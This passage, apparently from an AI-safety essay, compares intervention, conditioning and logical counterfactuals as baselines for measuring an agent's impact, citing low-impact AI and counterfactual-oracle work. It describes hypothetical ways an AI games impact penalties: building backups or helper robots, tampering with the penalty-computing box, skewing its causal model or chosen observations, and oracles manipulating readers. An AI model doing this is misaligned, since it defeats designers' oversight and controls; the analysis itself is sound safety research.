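With the standby program, the agent's effect, as measured by intervention, falls to zero. Conditioning still gives about 83 crates, all from the link between dead signals and blackouts. Supposing an empty order gives about 40, which are due to the forecaster. So none of the three methods counts the 60 crates the agent orders as its effect.

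### If another agent would take its place

The standby program illustrates a mild form of an objection to all three methods. People who want an AI system enough to build one will probably start another if the first is missing. The world without this agent may then be no safer or emptier than the world with it, and comparing the two worlds will miss any harm that both agents would do.

*Low impact*, an article on AI systems that avoid large side effects, credits Armstrong with first noticing the problem. It describes two AIs that share a task, each of which would do all of it if the other did nothing. Each AI therefore calculates that its own contribution makes almost no difference, though together they may change a great deal. In the store, the agent and the standby program might both throw out the stock. Measured by intervention, neither would affect the number of crates, because the other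 would have thrown them out anyway.

If an owner plans to improve matters by unplugging the machine, zero is the right estimate of its effect, because the standby program will do the same thing. But if she wants to know whether programs like this are good for the store, she needs to imagine the store without the standby program too.

She can also remove the standby program. Holding both machines off gives 39.96 crates again, and with conditioning she can suppose that both start signals failed. This works only for replacements she can name, not for a program that somebody would write next month because this one was missing. The more replacements she removes, the less realistic the modeled world becomes.

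Asking each agent to assume that the others are off creates a new danger. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme for aiming a laser at an asteroid, each of two AIs supplies one coordinate and cares only about worlds where the other never started. *High impact from low impact continued* points out that one of them could build a robot that supplies the right coordinate if the other AI is off and does something else if that AI is on. The robot has to be harmless only in the world where the other AI is off, but both are actually running. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but say this patches one problem and doesn't prove that no others remain.

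People could instead commit in advance to leaving the place empty for a while. *Humans get different counterfactuals* offers the two-stage start signal for this. According to the post, nobody should use the method if the failure itself would be extremely dangerous, since it will sometimes happen.

Supposing an empty order handles replacements that run the same program, because they all then order nothing. In the standby row, the figure would fall from 59.94 to 0. The supposition may not cover a replacement that behaves much the same but runs different code.

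The agent could also build the replacement itself. *Low impact* describes an AI that makes a backup during one task so that neither counts as making a difference during the next. If the designers respond by making the AI count its effects across tasks, it has a reason to influence them to give it tasks with less impact. This seems to me the most serious version of the problem, because the other replacements exist for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

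### Why the purpose has to come first

*Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* compares ways of carrying out a judge's instruction. A journalist testifying at a murder trial mentions that the accused took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he hadn't. A juror has seen the accused's gang tattoo and knows that everyone in the gang joined the brawl.

If the juror conditions on the accused having taken no part in the brawl, the tattoo needs another explanation, perhaps a mad tattooist who works on people in their sleep. If the juror intervenes instead, gang membership can still explain the tattoo, because it is a cause of taking part and the intervention leaves it unchanged. But the remarks in court are effects of taking part. If the juror keeps them, the likeliest explanation is a conspiracy to frame the accused, which suggests that he is innocent. The judge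 gave the instruction so that the accused could have a fair trial, and did not intend the juror to draw any of these inferences.

An agent that sets its start signal to off has to be just as careful about the signal's effects. If it keeps its observation of 100 crates on the shelves, it will conclude that somebody else delivered 60 of them. It has to drop its startup log, its order and everything else downstream of the signal before it predicts the stock.

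The post also considers a juror who watched the brawl and would have to deny much of their own experience. It suggests that this juror reason as someone who knew nothing special about the accused would. For an agent asking about its own activation, this means using the probabilities from before it started.

#### Measuring the agent's effect

Causal intervention is the best of the three methods for measuring what an agent changes. It doesn't credit the agent with crates that a blackout would have spoiled, or with the forecaster's 40 crates, which were on the shelves before the machine started. Conditioning works equally well if the start signal really is independent.

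The main argument against intervention is that it leaves out influence through predictions. An owner considering a permanent switch to a program that orders nothing should expect to lose 100 crates, not 60, because the forecaster will find out from her simulations and stop stocking.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose another measure, which shows how conditioning can mislead. They observe that if no trace remains of someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. They would therefore measure an AI's impact by how much of the future an ideal observer would have to examine to tell whether the AI had been on. In the cold store, the observer could tell quickly by looking for spoiled stock, although the agent never spoils any. Detectability is a good sign of impact only if the start signal has no connection with what the observer sees except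 through the agent.

For an agent that is already running, a world where it does nothing from now on can be a more useful comparison than one where it never started. Naiff and Goel call this the future inaction baseline. It includes the agent's past deliveries, so the agent has no reason to throw them away, and it doesn't require imagining a different past. But a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend will crash, so inaction is a poor standard of harmlessness in that case. The comparison also has to run long enough to catch delayed effects. Naiff and Goel think a baseline where the agent stopped acting a short time ago may be a reasonable compromise, since undoing recent changes is often desirable, while people may have come to depend on older ones.

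None of these baselines determines which differences matter. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the amount of matter displaced, killing every human would count as trivial in comparison.

#### Explaining why the agent exists

Conditioning suits an agent that wants to know why it is running better than intervention does, because conditioning keeps the arrows from the causes of the agent's activation and intervention deletes them. The chance of a bad grid is about 0.05% if the signal arrived and 83% if it failed, so a working grid probably contributed to the agent's activation.

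Conditioning can't distinguish a cause from a symptom, however. A dark street lamp outside the store might be as good a sign of a dead signal as a bad grid is. To tell them apart, the agent can intervene further upstream. If it sets the grid to bad, the chance that the signal arrives drops from 0.9999 to 0.5, but switching off the lamp changes nothing. A good explanation therefore uses conditioning to find possible causes and intervention to test them.

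The program's answer may also partly explain why it was installed. The owner bought the program because it orders crates, and she would have had no reason to install it if it ordered nothing. Supposing that the program gives a particular result can capture this, but only if the graph includes her reasons for buying it. Infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses the wider question of origins.

#### Choosing a policy that copies share

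If several copies of a program face the same choice, each should suppose that the program's result is different everywhere. In the paperclip and staple example, intervening on a single agent's action holds the other's fixed, so working for itself always looks better by one item. Supposing a different result changes both agents' actions, and cooperation then looks better by ten to one.

Conditioning on the action leads to the same decision here, because each agent's choice is good evidence about the other's. But conditioning would also treat the choice as evidence about things no copy affects, such as the heatwave that might lead the store's program to order nothing.

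*On Functional Decision Theory* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares give no general method for supposing a different result, which is one reason against this approach. It also discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see a million dollars in the box. Functional decision theory treats this observation as irrelevant to the choice, because what matters is what the box would contain if the theory recommended something else.

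An agent in the store can likewise see the forecaster's 40 crates, yet it reports that there would be none without its order. That is wrong as a forecast of what will remain if somebody shuts the agent down this afternoon, but it makes sense as advice, given before the forecaster has run her simulation, on what sort of program to be.

### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

The problem is easier when the agent is present and only its output is missing. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Its answers can still change what it predicts, as when investors respond to a profit forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

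Suppose the question concerns a quantity F, and the oracle answers o. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy, for example with −(F − o)². If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone sees the answer. It therefore does best by giving

o = E(F | erasure)

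which is the value to expect if the answer goes unread. It gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it scores nothing whenever it has any.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies in a world where nobody sees its forecasts. If people did see a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the oracle should forecast 6, though publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle designed to make published forecasts come true would forecast 10.5 instead. As expected, the network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden but not when people read them.

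The world after an erasure still contains the oracle, along with people who know that they asked it something and got no answer, so that world can't stand in for one where nobody ever built the oracle. But the oracle avoids two problems that an agent faces when modeling its own absence. It doesn't know while answering whether an erasure will follow, so it never has to condition on something it knows to be false. And erasures really happen, so it can learn from them.

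If a random device decides when to erase, conditioning on an erasure gives the same result as intervening to cause one. But if a rival runs a copy of the oracle and reads its output, the hidden answer still affects the world, and the oracle may again have an incentive to choose its answer for that effect.

A second oracle also brings back the replacement problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to ask another oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first may foresee this and predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. They want the expected value of F given that both answers are missing, but the first oracle is rewarded for predicting F given only that its own answer is missing.

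*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds a similar oracle by intervention. The oracle plans its answer in a modeled world where people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real world. No answers are erased, but the oracle never observes what people do when they see a blank screen. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people saw an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them no more about the current question than a blank screen would. The warning about second oracles applies here too.

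### Can the agent shape its own baseline?

An agent that loses a point for every crate by which the stock differs from its baseline has a reason to prefer a baseline close to the actual stock. With about 100 crates on the shelves and a baseline of 39.96, it loses about 60 points. If the baseline, which is its estimate of the stock had it never been activated, rose to 100, the penalty would disappear without anyone moving a crate.

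Armstrong and Levinstein's AI calculates its penalty using its own probabilities, and they raise the unsolved problem that it might modify the part of itself that produces them. They aren't fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions were committed too. If the penalty refers to whatever a certain box outputs, the AI can tamper with the box, and a sloppy definition might let it tamper with the box's inputs instead. Naiff and Goel assume that the agent doesn't cheat in this way.

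With intervention, the agent would have to distort the causal graph to skew the baseline, perhaps by adding a clerk who orders 60 crates whenever the machine stays dark. The owner can expose this by disconnecting the wire for a few days. Conditioning gives the agent another way to skew the baseline, because it can also choose which observations to set aside. If it keeps its observation of the town's lights, the baseline is 40 crates, and if it drops that observation, the baseline is 6.7. The owner would need many years of records to tell which is right, since the signal fails only about six times in 27 years.

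Of the three methods, supposing a different answer leaves the most room for distortion. The agent can decide which other programs count as versions of its own and which facts of arithmetic stay fixed, and no experiment will contradict its choices. In the original store, it could defend either 0 or 39.96, whichever suited it.

The order changes if the agent shapes the world instead of its model. The agent cannot change today's baseline, because nothing it does after starting can alter what would have happened if this morning's signal had failed. A commenter on *Acausal trade barriers* suspected that an agent rewarded for its own impact would replace other contributors with its own subagents. In the store, it might send the forecaster home and order her 40 crates itself, but it would gain nothing, because she still stocks them in the world where the agent was never activated.

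The agent can change tomorrow's baseline by installing a backup today. Under intervention or conditioning, the world where tomorrow's signal fails then includes the backup's order. The third method, supposing a different answer, resists this manipulation as long as the backup runs the same program as the agent.

Holtman's approach removes one incentive to distort the model. It scores the learning system only on how closely its model matches the environment, and leaves the pursuit of reward to a separate planning step. The designers still have to protect the hardware that runs both. They could also fix the baseline before the agent starts, but it would go out of date. If the forecaster retires, the penalty will still be based on her 40 crates, and the agent will have a reason to order 40 in her place because the penalty will treat that as doing nothing.
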